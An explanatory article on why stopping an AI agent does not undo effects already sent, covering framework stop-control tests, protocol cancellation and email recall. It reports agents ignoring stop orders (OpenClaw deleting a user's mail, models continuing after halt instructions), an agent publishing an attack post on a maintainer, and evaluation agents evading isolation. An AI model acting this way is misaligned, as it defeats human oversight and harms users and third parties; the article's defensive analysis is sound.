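# Irreversible effects already sent when an AI agent is stopped

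## What does stopping an agent stop, and what has already left?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Agents send email, pay bills, publish posts, delete files and operate machinery for a person or a company. A stop is any command meant to end the agent's activity. Whoever runs the agent can usually stop it by pressing a button, sending a cancel request, setting a timeout or killing the process.

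Stopping an agent prevents further actions but does not recall those it has already handed to somebody else, just as an email stays in the recipient's mailbox after the sender turns off the computer. Changes outside the agent's own memory and workspace are called external effects. Some are easy to reverse, but an effect is irreversible if the responsible party cannot restore what was there before with the authority, saved data and time it has. Whether an effect is irreversible therefore depends on the setting. A deletion that can ruin a firm without backups might take another firm ten minutes to undo.

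### How an action leaves the agent

The language model in an AI agent only takes in and produces text, so it cannot send anything itself. The software around it, called the harness, carries out its actions. At each turn, the harness gives the model the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model then writes either an ordinary reply or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its details, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email. The harness runs the tool call, usually by sending a request over the network to an outside service. The service acts on the request and returns a result, which the harness adds to the conversation before the model's next turn. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool, or when somebody stops it.

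A single email can pass through five stages on this route, and a stop is worth something different at each.

| Stage | Where the email is | What a stop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The model has written the tool call, and the harness has not run it | Drop it, with no outside trace |
| Held | It waits in a queue or for a person's approval | Discard it, if the stop also clears the queue |
| Dispatched | The harness has sent the request, and the mail service has not yet accepted it | Perhaps catch it, if the tool can still abort the request |
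| Committed | The mail service has accepted it for delivery | Nothing |
| Seen by others | The recipient has read it, forwarded it or acted on it | Nothing, and deleting the message would not help much either |

Many agents have no stage where a proposed action is held before it is sent. The harness dispatches the action a fraction of a second after the model proposes it, so the only realistic time to stop an email is before the model proposes it.

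The most important distinction is between dispatched and committed effects. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), which tests the stop controls in six open-source frameworks for building agents, places the boundary at the commit point, after which the tool can no longer revoke the effect by itself. For an email, the commit point is the handover for delivery, and for a payment, it is the request that captures the money. Earlier steps, such as drafting the text or submitting the request to an approval queue, do not yet count as execution.

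Between dispatch and the commit point, an action is in flight and may or may not take effect. A stop may make the harness give up waiting for the mail service's answer, but it does not recall the request. The service may accept the email a moment later, so the email arrives even though the user sees "cancelled". Khan calls this a cancellation orphan. An orphaned effect is one that happens after the harness has reported the run as cancelled.

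Khan also sets out a four-clause contract for what an operator may reasonably expect of the stop controls. While a run waits for approval, none of the effects behind the approval step happens. An effect that a person rejects never happens. When a paused run resumes, each effect happens at most once. After the caller sees that a run has ended by cancellation or timeout, no further effect of that run occurs. None of the six frameworks kept the whole contract. Keeping it would still not undo this morning's email, because the contract covers only effects that have not yet happened, and Khan deliberately leaves rollback out.

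### The OpenClaw inbox

The best-known case of an agent that did not stop when told to dates from February 2026 and involved OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes instructions through ordinary chat apps. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes OpenClaw's website, which opens by promising to clear the user's inbox and send emails. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran it on a Mac mini at home. For some weeks she had tried it on a small "toy" inbox, where it suggested what to archive or delete and then waited for her approval. She then made the same request for her real inbox, with the condition "don't action until I tell you to".

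The real inbox was much bigger, and working through it filled the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. When a long session fills the window, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a shorter version. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to lossy image compression. By Yue's account, compaction removed her instruction but kept the task. She was not sure that this was the whole explanation. She had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files and thought she might have missed one, according to her comments quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

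Yue had in effect asked for a confirmation gate, a component that holds an action until a person approves it. But her request existed only as a sentence in the model's instructions. No software stood between the model's delete commands and Gmail, so nothing held the commands back once that sentence was gone.

Willison (2026), a programmer, reposted Yue's account on his weblog with a description of her screenshot, which shows the agent running shell commands against her Gmail account. A comment in one command described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, and another described a plan to keep looping until all the old mail was gone. Yue asked what was going on at 6:00 pm, then typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the commands kept coming. She could not stop the agent from her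 phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes on it, which stopped the agent. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces a later message in which she describes killing the processes.

Chat messages to OpenClaw can take two routes, which may explain why typing failed. OpenClaw's *Slash commands*, in the version that shipped that month, describes a fast path on which the harness handles a message consisting only of a command immediately, bypassing the queue and the model. The harness passes everything else to the model as conversation text. According to later OpenClaw documentation, a new message by default reaches the model after the current tool calls finish and before the next model call. The setting in February may have been different. If it was the same, a shell command looping through an inbox would have kept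 Yue's messages waiting until the loop ended, and the model would then still have had to comply.

Another user told Yue on X that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run. PC Gamer noticed that she had tried several variations but never that word alone. Within days of her post, OpenClaw (2026) released version 2026.2.24, which added "stop openclaw" and an exact match for "do not do that" to the phrases that trigger an abort, and allowed trailing punctuation. The release notes do not mention Yue. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, contains all three phrases she typed. This is an improvement, but a frightened user still has to think of an exact phrase and send it as a message on its own.

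Accounts differ on how much email she lost. When asked afterwards, the agent generated an apology stating that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". "Hundreds" is an estimate at best, because it comes from a language model's description of its own conduct and not from a log. Ahmed reports that the researcher Kate Crawford, speaking at Mobile World Congress a few days later, referred to the "entire inbox", which is a good deal more.

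Most or all of the email was probably recoverable. Archiving a message in Gmail only removes it from the inbox. A deleted message goes to the bin, where the user can restore it until it is permanently deleted after 30 days or when somebody empties the bin, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. The commands in the screenshot and the apology both refer to trashing messages, and neither mentions emptying the bin. In the terms used above, permanent deletion had therefore not reached its commit point, and Yue had until late March to restore the messages. Neither her quoted posts nor the press coverage mentions whether she did.

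All of this rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots. PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real, and the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page uses the cautious wording "Reportedly Tried to Delete" in its entry's title. But the later change to the stop phrases fits her account well, and she had little to gain from a story in which she calls herself the rookie.

### How many effects escape

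Suppose an agent starts doing something wrong at a steady rate, a person notices, and the person stops it. The number of effects that escape is roughly:

*escaped effects = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to arrive) + actions in flight*

In an example with invented numbers, an agent sends 2 unwanted emails a second. Its user takes 20 seconds to notice and 5 to decide to stop it. The stop takes 1 second to reach the harness, and by then 3 more emails are in flight. The total is 2 × (20 + 5 + 1) + 3 = 55 emails.

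A faster button shortens only the time the stop takes to arrive, and even if the stop arrived instantly, 53 emails would still get out. If the user noticed after 5 seconds instead of 20, the total would be 25. Slowing the agent reduces every part of the total, including the emails in flight. With 3 in flight at 2 a second, each email takes about a second and a half to reach its commit point, so halving the rate would halve the number in transit, and about 28 would escape in all. If nobody is watching, the time to notice matters far more than everything else, because an agent sending 2 emails a second would send 57,600 during eight hours of sleep.

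The arrival term stays small only as long as the stop works. Yue's first "Do not do that" and her "STOP OPENCLAW" have timestamps two minutes apart, so at least a minute passed between them, and then she still had to get to the Mac mini. Nobody has published how fast the agent was trashing her mail. At the invented rate of 2 emails a second, each additional minute would have added 120. A working stop button would have helped her more than noticing the problem sooner, whereas in the first example noticing sooner would have helped more.

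The formula counts effects, and one tool call can produce many. An agent that can run shell commands can put a whole loop into one call, so a single action "in flight" may represent several hundred emails. OpenClaw is one such agent, and Willison shows its shell tool in a list from one of its sessions. The formula also treats everything in flight as lost, which is pessimistic when the tool can abort a request halfway.

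### Not obeyed, late, or already out

People describe quite different events with the words "I couldn't stop it", and the remedies have little in common.

Sometimes an agent receives a stop message and keeps starting new tool calls. This happened to Yue at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 because her messages went to the model as conversation instead of to the harness as a command. A better-behaved model might have complied, but a stop that depends on compliance is weakest when the model is already ignoring instructions. The remedy is a stop that the harness or the operating system carries out whatever the model writes next, and that covers everything the agent has started. OpenClaw's instructions for stopping a task treat background processes separately, and to end one the user has to ask the agent to run a kill command, which is risky in an emergency because the agent may not comply.

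A stop can also work perfectly and still come too late. In the example with 55 emails, the harness carried out the stop within a second, but by then the agent had been sending for 26 seconds. A more reliable stop would not have prevented any of those emails, while an earlier warning or a slower agent would have prevented some.

Stopping an agent cannot recall an email that has passed its commit point, and a faster stop helps only with later emails. When Yue killed the processes, the agent stopped binning messages, but those already binned stayed in the bin until somebody moved them back. If the agent had been sending emails instead, stopping it at the same moment would have prevented just as many further actions, but hundreds of messages would have remained in other people's mailboxes, where she could not retrieve them. An operator can put a staging gate before the commit point, so that the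 action is still waiting when the stop comes. Once an email has gone, the operator can only compensate with a new action, such as a correction or an apology, which offsets the first but does not erase it.

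## Why do actions take effect after a stop is acknowledged?

When a harness reports that it has cancelled a run, it has often only stopped waiting for a tool to finish, while the tool itself keeps running and can still send an email.

Most developers get the harness's loop from an agent framework, a library that also provides controls for cancelling a run, limiting its time and pausing it for approval. A weakness in one of those controls can affect any agent that relies on it.

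### How Khan tested the controls

For each clause of the contract on approval, rejection, resuming and cancellation, Khan decided in advance what would violate it, then wrote the smallest program that could show a violation. These programs, called probes, use ordinary functions in place of the agent's steps and involve no language model. Each "effect" is a line that a tool adds to a log where a real tool would pass its commit point. Each probe therefore either shows a violation or doesn't, and every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

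| What happened | LangGraph | LlamaIndex Workflows | Microsoft Agent Framework | OpenAI Agents SDK | CrewAI | LangGraph.js |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action ran while an approval was pending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No such control | Yes |
| An action ran twice when the run resumed | Yes | No | No | No | – | Yes |
| An action on a worker thread landed after cancellation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
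| An action in asynchronous code landed after cancellation | No | – | No | No | – | Yes |
| An action landed after the caller saw a timeout | Yes | No | Yes | No | No, but see below | Yes |

A dash marks a combination that Khan did not test or that does not exist. CrewAI has no approval step before a tool runs, because it asks a person for feedback afterwards. LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the six columns represent five independent designs. The results are for mid-2026 releases, and later versions may behave differently.

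Khan, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, has some interest in finding faults because the paper also proposes a repair, called SoundGate. But the probes need no paid access to a model, so a sceptic can rerun them cheaply. They cannot measure how often these failures happen to real users.

### A cancelled run whose tool keeps going

The orphaned effect on a worker thread comes about in four steps.

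1. The harness runs on an event loop, a single thread of execution that switches between tasks whenever one of them is waiting for something.
2. The model calls an email tool written as ordinary blocking code, which would freeze the event loop until it finished. The framework therefore hands the tool to a second thread, called a worker thread, and the run waits for its result.
3. The user cancels. The event loop raises an error at the point where the run is waiting, the run ends there, and the caller sees that it has ended.
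4. Nothing interrupts the worker thread. It finishes its request, and the email goes out.

All five Python frameworks failed this test. When the tool was asynchronous code, which hands control back to the event loop while it waits, the three Python frameworks that Khan tested cancelled it cleanly. In JavaScript, cancellation failed even for asynchronous code, because a program cannot interrupt a promise, the object that represents a pending result. Whether "cancel" stops an email can therefore depend on the email tool's language and whether its code is asynchronous, which the person pressing the button doesn't see.

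Khan also ran the probes on Temporal, a general-purpose engine for long-running workflows. When a blocking tool never contacted the engine, its action took effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. When the same tool sent regular progress signals, called heartbeats, it received the cancellation through them and did nothing further. So a tool can respond to a stop if its developer makes it check for one.

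Khan ranks orphaned effects below failures of the approval step because each case involves only one in-flight effect. That is right for a tool that sends one email, but a tool that works through a mailing list on a worker thread could email the rest of the list after the run has officially ended. Killing the whole process would also end the thread, but nobody would know how far down the list it had got.

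### Effects that land after a timeout

A timeout is an automatic stop. Suppose a harness allows a payment tool 30 seconds and the payment takes 32. The harness reports a timeout at 30 seconds, and the money moves at 32. The timeout means only that no answer came in time, not that the payment failed. Khan calls the late effect a timeout zombie. It is more dangerous than an orphan because somebody who sees an error usually tries again, and the second attempt may pay the bill a second time.

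LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run in the versions that Khan tested, so the probes used a deadline set in the surrounding program. Both let effects land late. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the tool had finished, and only then reported the timeout. No effect followed the report, but the deadline had prevented nothing. The OpenAI Agents SDK takes the most careful approach, since it does not allow its timeout to be attached to a tool that it cannot interrupt. This is inconvenient, but developers learn about the limitation while writing the code rather than later.

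### Actions that run twice on resume

Some frameworks save a run's progress only between steps. If a run pauses for approval in the middle of a step, the framework later restarts that step from its first line, which can repeat effects the step has already caused. For example, a step might charge a customer's card and then request a manager's approval to ship the goods. When the manager approves, the framework restarts the step and charges the customer again.

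In the test, LangGraph and LangGraph.js both repeated work they had already completed. According to Khan, LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour. The other three frameworks keep a record of completed work and do not repeat it.

Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. The step containing the approval request started again on resume in all 1,000, but each effect in a step that had already finished happened only once. A developer can therefore avoid the double charge by putting the charge in its own step before the approval. A payment service that recognises and ignores repeated requests would also help.

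Crashes can have a similar result. Khan reported to LangGraph's developers that a crash during saving makes a completed step run again on one machine but not on another. Several other developers reproduced the fault. Killing a process affects the framework in the same way as a crash, so anyone who kills an agent in a hurry, as Yue did with OpenClaw, should check what it had finished before restarting it.

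### Actions that run while a person is deciding

Khan considers this the most serious failure because it defeats the purpose of asking for approval. Suppose an agent is handling an employee's departure. In one turn, it asks to delete her account, which needs a manager's approval, and emails the whole team that she has left, which doesn't. The framework runs the two actions in parallel, and the approval request pauses only its own branch, so the email goes out while the manager is still reviewing the request. If the manager rejects the request because the agent picked the wrong employee, the team has already received the email.

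LangGraph groups parallel actions into steps, and pausing for approval does not stop the other actions in the same step. In the random workflows, all 577 effects in the same step as an approval request happened during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects due in later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 effects that came after the approval on the same branch. Answering the request faster does not help, because the parallel action finishes before LangGraph returns control to anyone who could answer. In a demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

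This happens only when a model issues the two actions together. Khan gave several models ten invented tasks and counted how often they put a consequential action in the same turn as a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. The rates varied widely between tasks, with GPT-4o reaching 75% on a clean-up task.

Khan then ran live models in LangGraph on the three tasks most likely to provoke the pattern. The consequential action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 of 300 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 of 300 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none of 300 with a DeepSeek model. Whenever a model produced the pattern, the action went ahead. GPT-4o gave similar results on LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

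That perfect record depends a good deal on how Khan set up the test, with the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on the branch beside it. If a developer attaches the approval to the consequential action itself, the harmless lookup runs early and the action waits, as the 363 effects behind an approval did. The live runs show the danger of relying on one approval to cover the whole run, but not that a deletion with its own approval step goes ahead without it.

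The pattern was much less common in ordinary work. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which the model looks up and changes bookings or orders. In 71 turns that contained a consequential action, neither model added a harmless lookup. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. However, GPT-4o combined two or more consequential actions in 9 of its 52 such turns, which is arguably worse, while Claude never did.

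The type of task seems to matter more than the model's caution. Khan also wrote five tasks that call for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a colleague, and GPT-4o issued both at once in all 500 runs. Many real jobs have this form. Yet none of the 13 public bug reports that Khan classed as direct examples of failing stop controls describes an action that ran while its user was deciding. This fits Khan's description of the gap as latent. Users may not notice when it happens, or it may be rare.

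### The framework designers' side

The frameworks' designers chose to run branches in parallel because an agent finishes sooner when it looks up a flight, a hotel and a calendar at the same time. Pausing all three whenever a fourth branch has a question would slow the agent down. Effects that continue after a stop therefore don't prove that the frameworks are broken. Khan agrees, and leaves it to the maintainers to say which behaviours are bugs and which are deliberate.

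No framework formally guarantees that a pause stops everything, so Khan describes the contract as implied and the failures as a mismatch between what operators assume and what they get. LangGraph's documentation, as Khan quotes it, describes the approval feature as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points". The graph is the whole workflow, so a reader could easily conclude that everything pauses. Temporal's documentation states more explicitly that cancellation depends on the tool's cooperation.

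Keeping the implied promise requires a tradeoff. Khan argues that if branches run in parallel and an approval pauses only its own branch, a framework has three options. It can make every consequential action wait for every approval in its step, which slows execution. It can let some actions run during the pause. Or it can send each action through a separate checkpoint that checks the pending decisions before allowing the action.

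The designers' defence is stronger for pauses than for cancellation. A developer can learn that an approval covers only one branch and design around it, but a user who reads "cancelled" has no reason to suspect that an email is still going out. The developer could warn the user with one line of text, such as "cancelling, one email may still be sent".

Even a harness designed to stop reliably can fail to do so. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 design decisions, each with a rule to test. One rule is that no new tool call or model request starts after a stop. Joshi's own harness passed the test of that rule but failed the wider checklist item on stopping, which fails if any part of it does. The rule is also weaker than Khan's contract because it doesn't cover the effects of tool calls already under way.

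### What "cancel" means between programs

The frameworks control the program they run in, but many agents rely on tools or other agents that run on somebody else's computer. Cancelling that work means sending a message that the remote system has to act on.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to the servers that run their tools. To cancel a request, the application sends the server a notification. Under MCP's November 2025 rules, the server "should" stop processing the request but may ignore the notification. In a technical standard, "should" means a strong recommendation, not a requirement, so a server can finish sending an email after a cancellation and still comply. The rules also recommend that the server not respond to a cancelled request, so the application may never find out that an email was sent just before the notification arrived.

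Timeouts work in much the same way. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, an application should cancel a request that has timed out and stop waiting for a response. Over a web connection, it cancels the request by closing the response stream.

According to the documentation for MCP's Ruby library, when an application cancels a request, the library does not kill the worker thread waiting on the network, so the thread stays blocked until the connection returns. On the server, a tool's own code has to check whether the request has been cancelled and stop at a safe point. A tool without that check cannot detect the cancellation.

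MCP handles long jobs better. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025) introduces an experimental feature that lets an application start a job, check its state and collect the result later. Cancelling the job returns its final state, so the application gets an answer even when the cancellation came too late.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that one agent uses to hand a task to another. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without revealing their plans or tools, so the agent that cancels a task may not be able to see what the other has already sent. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes the cancel command with the phrase "Cancels a task in progress." *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, from the software company Redpanda, gives more detail about the same command. It describes cancellation as "cooperative" and says that a task that has already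 finished comes back unchanged.

Slack, the workplace chat service, shows a stop button while an agent is working. According to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*, when a user clicks the button, Slack halts any message the agent is still writing and notifies the agent's developer. The developer's software must then end the work and update the displayed status. If it ends only the conversation, the agent looks stopped because its text has frozen, but any tool it was running continues.

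The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to text editors, makes cancellation optional because some software cannot react to it. For example, a program that does one job at a time will not read the cancellation until it has finished the job.

A protocol can still require an agent to report when it cannot cancel a task. The defence company Anduril makes software for directing autonomous systems, and its *CancelTask* immediately ends a task that has not yet been sent to an agent. Once the task has been sent, the agent decides whether it can still cancel. If it cannot, it must report a rejection and explain why. The task may still go ahead, but the operator knows that the stop failed and can try something else.

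### Asking the model to stop

A stop can also go to the language model as text, as Yue's messages to OpenClaw did. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a routine server check and told them to halt after their first or second command. Neither model stopped in any of the 40 runs. In half of the runs, the order arrived as a message in the conversation. The models acknowledged the order by mentioning it every time, but still finished the check. In the other half, the order appeared in a command's output, and the models never mentioned it.

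These are old models, and the result does not hold for every other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the order appeared in a command's output. Ignoring an order there is not clearly a fault, since anyone who can write to the output could plant one. When Munirathinam instead had the harness detect the order and end the loop itself, all 120 runs across six models stopped, as the design guaranteed.

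### When other agents have already used the bad output

When several agents work together, an operator can stop the faulty one completely and still see harmful actions for minutes afterwards, because other agents have already read what it wrote and continue to act on it.

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a smart home. A planning agent wrote a schedule for the devices once, at the start. An assistant read the schedule, answered users' questions and switched a desk lamp on and off. A separate automation agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. The researchers put a faulty entry in the schedule. Once the assistant had read it, the error stayed in its memory and affected every later turn.

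They then raised the alert at one of two moments. When it came before the assistant had read the schedule, rejecting the schedule prevented all faulty lamp commands, and all 45 answers to users were correct. When it came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, 7 faulty lamp commands had already committed, but 13 more could still be prevented. The first of those 13 was due 7.6 seconds later, which left time to act. The table shows the results of different responses to the late alert.

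| Response to the late alert | Faulty lamp commands afterwards | Commands from the healthy automation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 13 | 10 |
| Reject the planner's faulty schedule | 13 | 10 |
| Cut the planner off from the other agents | 11 | 10 |
| Stop the whole team, including the assistant | 0 | 10 |
| Block every device command | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock | 0 | 10 |

Rejecting the schedule at that point was no better than doing nothing. None of the 13 commands was in transit, and most did not exist yet. The assistant was going to create them later from its own memory, and nobody had told it to stop. Across their tests, Zhan and colleagues counted 76 preventable effects, only one of which an agent had issued by the time the alert came, so emptying a queue would have prevented almost none of them.

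Airlock records which agent has read what. After an alert, it uses that record to trace the faulty output and restricts the agents or permissions the output has reached. In its most selective setting, it removed only the assistant's permission to control the lamp. That protected the lamp, but the assistant kept giving users answers based on the faulty schedule. No response to the late alert, including Airlock's, produced correct answers.

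The comparison slightly favors Airlock, because the researchers built it and told it which output was faulty. In a real household, somebody would first have to work out that a schedule written by a different agent was causing the problem with the lamp, and the assistant would be switching the lamp in the meantime.

In a much larger case, in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation used a shared software repository as a message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Zhan and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but newly started agents built another board within two days. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stopping the first agents did not constrain the later ones, which could still reach a place to leave messages.

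## Can a sent message or a published post be recalled?

Sending an email or publishing a post puts a copy on somebody else's system. The sender can recall it only if that system will delete the copy on request, and even then some people may already have read it.

### The handover in email

Mail servers pass messages to each other using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), a standard set out in *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008). A replacement was awaiting publication in May 2026, according to *Revision of core Email specifications*, a status page from the IETF, which maintains the standard. Sending a message takes four steps.

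1. The sending program gives the sender's address.
2. It gives the address of each recipient.
3. It transmits the text and ends with a line containing only a full stop.
4. The receiving server processes the message and replies. The reply "250 OK" means that the server has accepted the message and taken full responsibility for it.

Stopping an agent prevents delivery of an email if it happens before the sending program transmits the final full stop, which marks the end of the message. The program can issue a reset command, which makes the server discard the addresses and the text. Killing the program also works, because the server must cancel an unfinished message when the connection drops. After the server has accepted the message, the reset command has no effect, and SMTP, the protocol for sending email, has no other command to recall it.

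After sending the full stop that marks the end of a message, the sending program cannot determine whether the server has accepted the message until the server replies. Klensin recommends waiting at least ten minutes for this reply, because a program that stops waiting too early will typically send the message again, and the recipient will get several copies. A harness that allows its email tool only 30 seconds falls far short of this.

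An accepted email may not be delivered immediately. If the next server is unreachable, the server that accepted the message queues it and keeps trying, generally for at least four or five days. An email accepted on Monday can therefore arrive on Friday, long after somebody has stopped the agent that wrote it. The server must not lose the message even if it crashes, and it must notify the sender if delivery fails permanently. These rules are meant to ensure that mail arrives, so they work against anyone trying to recall it.

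Many organisations send all their outgoing mail through their own server. If an agent's email is still queued there, an administrator may be able to delete it, although the agent no longer can. The administrator must hear about the problem before the next server accepts the message, which usually happens within seconds.

Adding a recall command to SMTP would be difficult. An email can pass through several servers, and a mailing list can turn it into thousands of copies. The command would have to reach every copy, and each server would have to check that the request came from the original sender so that people couldn't delete each other's mail.

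### Undo Send and message recall

Gmail and Microsoft's Outlook both have a button for taking back an email, but the two buttons do quite different things.

Gmail's Undo Send holds a message for a few seconds after the user clicks "Send", and clicking "Undo" during that time turns it back into a draft. The delay is five seconds by default, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*, and users can also choose 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* shows that "Message sent" appears on the screen while "Undo" is still available. After the delay, Gmail sends the message and cannot recall it.

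Undo Send offers little protection against an agent. If an agent sends 2 emails a second, a five-second delay holds back only about the last 10. The delay may not apply to the agent's emails at all, because it is mainly a feature of Gmail's website. The University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* warns staff and students that desktop and mobile apps may not offer it.

Microsoft can recall messages that have already arrived because it runs both the sender's and the recipient's mailboxes. According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, the service looks for the message in each recipient's mailbox and permanently deletes it, even if the recipient has read it. It keeps trying for up to 24 hours and sends the sender a report. Administrators can limit recall to unread messages. Outlook's recall window still describes this limit as if it always applied, which Microsoft acknowledges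 is out of date.

Exchange Online gives senders far longer to recall a message than Gmail does. Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) gives a default limit of 365 days, which administrators can change to between 5 minutes and 10 years. By default, a recalled message disappears without notice. This puzzled some people who had already read the message, so Microsoft added an optional notification.

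Until this summer, Exchange Online could recall messages only within one organisation. Microsoft is extending recall to messages sent to other organisations, but it works only if the receiving organisation has switched the feature on and listed the sender's organisation as one it trusts to delete mail from its mailboxes (*Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online*, 2026). Microsoft planned to finish the rollout by early September, and its *Introducing Exchange Online Cross-tenant Message Recall* (2026) listed the feature as "rolling out" on 18 August.

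The table shows what a sender who uses Microsoft's service can expect.

| Where the copy is | Can the sender recall it? |
|---|---|
| A colleague's mailbox | Usually, even after the colleague has read it |
| A mailbox in the same organisation that gets the colleague's mail automatically | Usually |
| A mailbox to which the colleague forwarded it by hand or with an inbox rule | No |
| Another organisation that uses Microsoft 365 | Only if that organisation has allowed it |
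| Gmail, Proton Mail or any other service | No |

According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026), somebody who sends company secrets to a Gmail address by mistake can do nothing about it. The publication sees the main benefit of the new cross-tenant recall feature as retrieving confidential information sent by mistake to trusted partners. The feature is an improvement for two companies that work together every day, but it will rarely help with an agent that emails strangers, because their organisations have no reason to put the sender on a list.

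### Stopping a bulk send

Suppose an agent is emailing a price list to 1,000 customers, one message each, and somebody stops it after 400. Those 400 customers keep the list. Message 401 may be on its way, and the other 599 customers get nothing.

If the agent gives one message many recipients, a stop affects them as a group. SMTP requires every server to accept at least 100 recipients per message, so the agent could send the price list in ten batches of 100. If the agent is stopped before it sends the final full stop of a batch, nobody in that batch gets the email. If it is stopped after the server has accepted the batch, all 100 do. An agent that writes to a mailing-list address sends a single message and the list's server makes the copies, so stopping the agent after that has no effect. The same applies if a commercial mailing service receives the whole job in one request. To stop the remaining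 messages, the operator has to cancel the job with the service.

Restarting the agent can be worse than stopping it. If it begins from the top of the list, the first 400 customers get the email a second time. To resume from the right place, it needs a record of every message a server has accepted, saved somewhere that survives the stop. If the stop came after the agent finished sending message 401 but before the server replied, even a perfect record can't show whether the server accepted it. If that message was a price list, sending it again makes sense because a duplicate is only a nuisance. If it was an order to a supplier, a duplicate could bring two deliveries, so somebody should ask the supplier first.

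### Deleting chat messages

Chat services can delete sent messages more effectively than email services can, because one company usually controls the whole channel. When the sender deletes a message, it disappears from everybody's screen.

Time limits for recalling a message vary widely. Apple gives iMessage users two minutes to unsend a message. WhatsApp allows about two days to delete one for everyone. Telegram generally gives bots, the type of account an agent would normally use, 48 hours to delete a message. If an agent sends its contacts nonsense at 6 pm on Friday and its owner finds out at 9 am on Monday, 63 hours have passed and all three limits have expired.

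The way somebody stops an agent can also make the clean-up harder. On Slack, a bot can delete only its own messages. If the owner stops the bot by revoking its access, it can no longer delete what it posted, and an administrator may have to do so.

Deletion also removes only the copies inside the chat service. A phone may already have shown the message in a notification, and anyone who saw it could have taken a screenshot.

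### The post about Scott Shambaugh

A public post is harder to withdraw than a chat message because nobody knows who has a copy. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires human involvement in new contributions. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. Shambaugh describes the aftermath in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent also advertised its post by replying to the rejection with a link to it, according to Willison's (2026) note of the same title.

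The agent ran on OpenClaw, the software that deleted Yue's email. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of a later post by Shambaugh, the operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the agent's profile then stated it would "cease all activity indefinitely", and that the operator deleted the machines it had run on.

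That stopped the agent but did not remove the post. The post had a GitHub address, so deleting the operator's own machines would not have taken it down either.

Many people read the post. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where somebody had linked directly to its blog instead of to his account or the original discussion. This is a rough estimate by the person the post attacked, based only on the comments he happened to find. But the pattern is plausible, because few readers of an angry post check the other side.

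The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the attack containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. The site withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. Shambaugh guesses that a chatbot could not open his blog, which blocks AI scrapers, and made up something plausible instead. An archived copy of the article remains, and Shambaugh links to it as evidence. Deleting the agent's post would not have corrected the article, which was a new text on a different site.

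Software makes other copies automatically. Search engines and web archives store pages they visit, and feed readers download new posts for their subscribers. Each may keep its copy after the original is gone. The author can ask for a copy to be removed, but has to find it first.

Deleting a harmful post is still worthwhile. If Shambaugh is right that most of the agent's supporters came through direct links to the post, taking the page down early would have broken those links and spared him some of the hostility. The operator should first save a private copy, along with the agent's instructions and logs. Shambaugh wanted to know whether a person had told the agent to attack him, and deleting the agent's machines made that harder to find out.

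### Why deletion does not undo disclosure

Deleting an email or post does not make people forget what they learned from it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023) points out that the recipient may have read or printed an email before it was successfully recalled. If the recipient's organisation has to preserve mail for a lawsuit, Microsoft's service also keeps a copy of the recalled message where lawyers can search for it.

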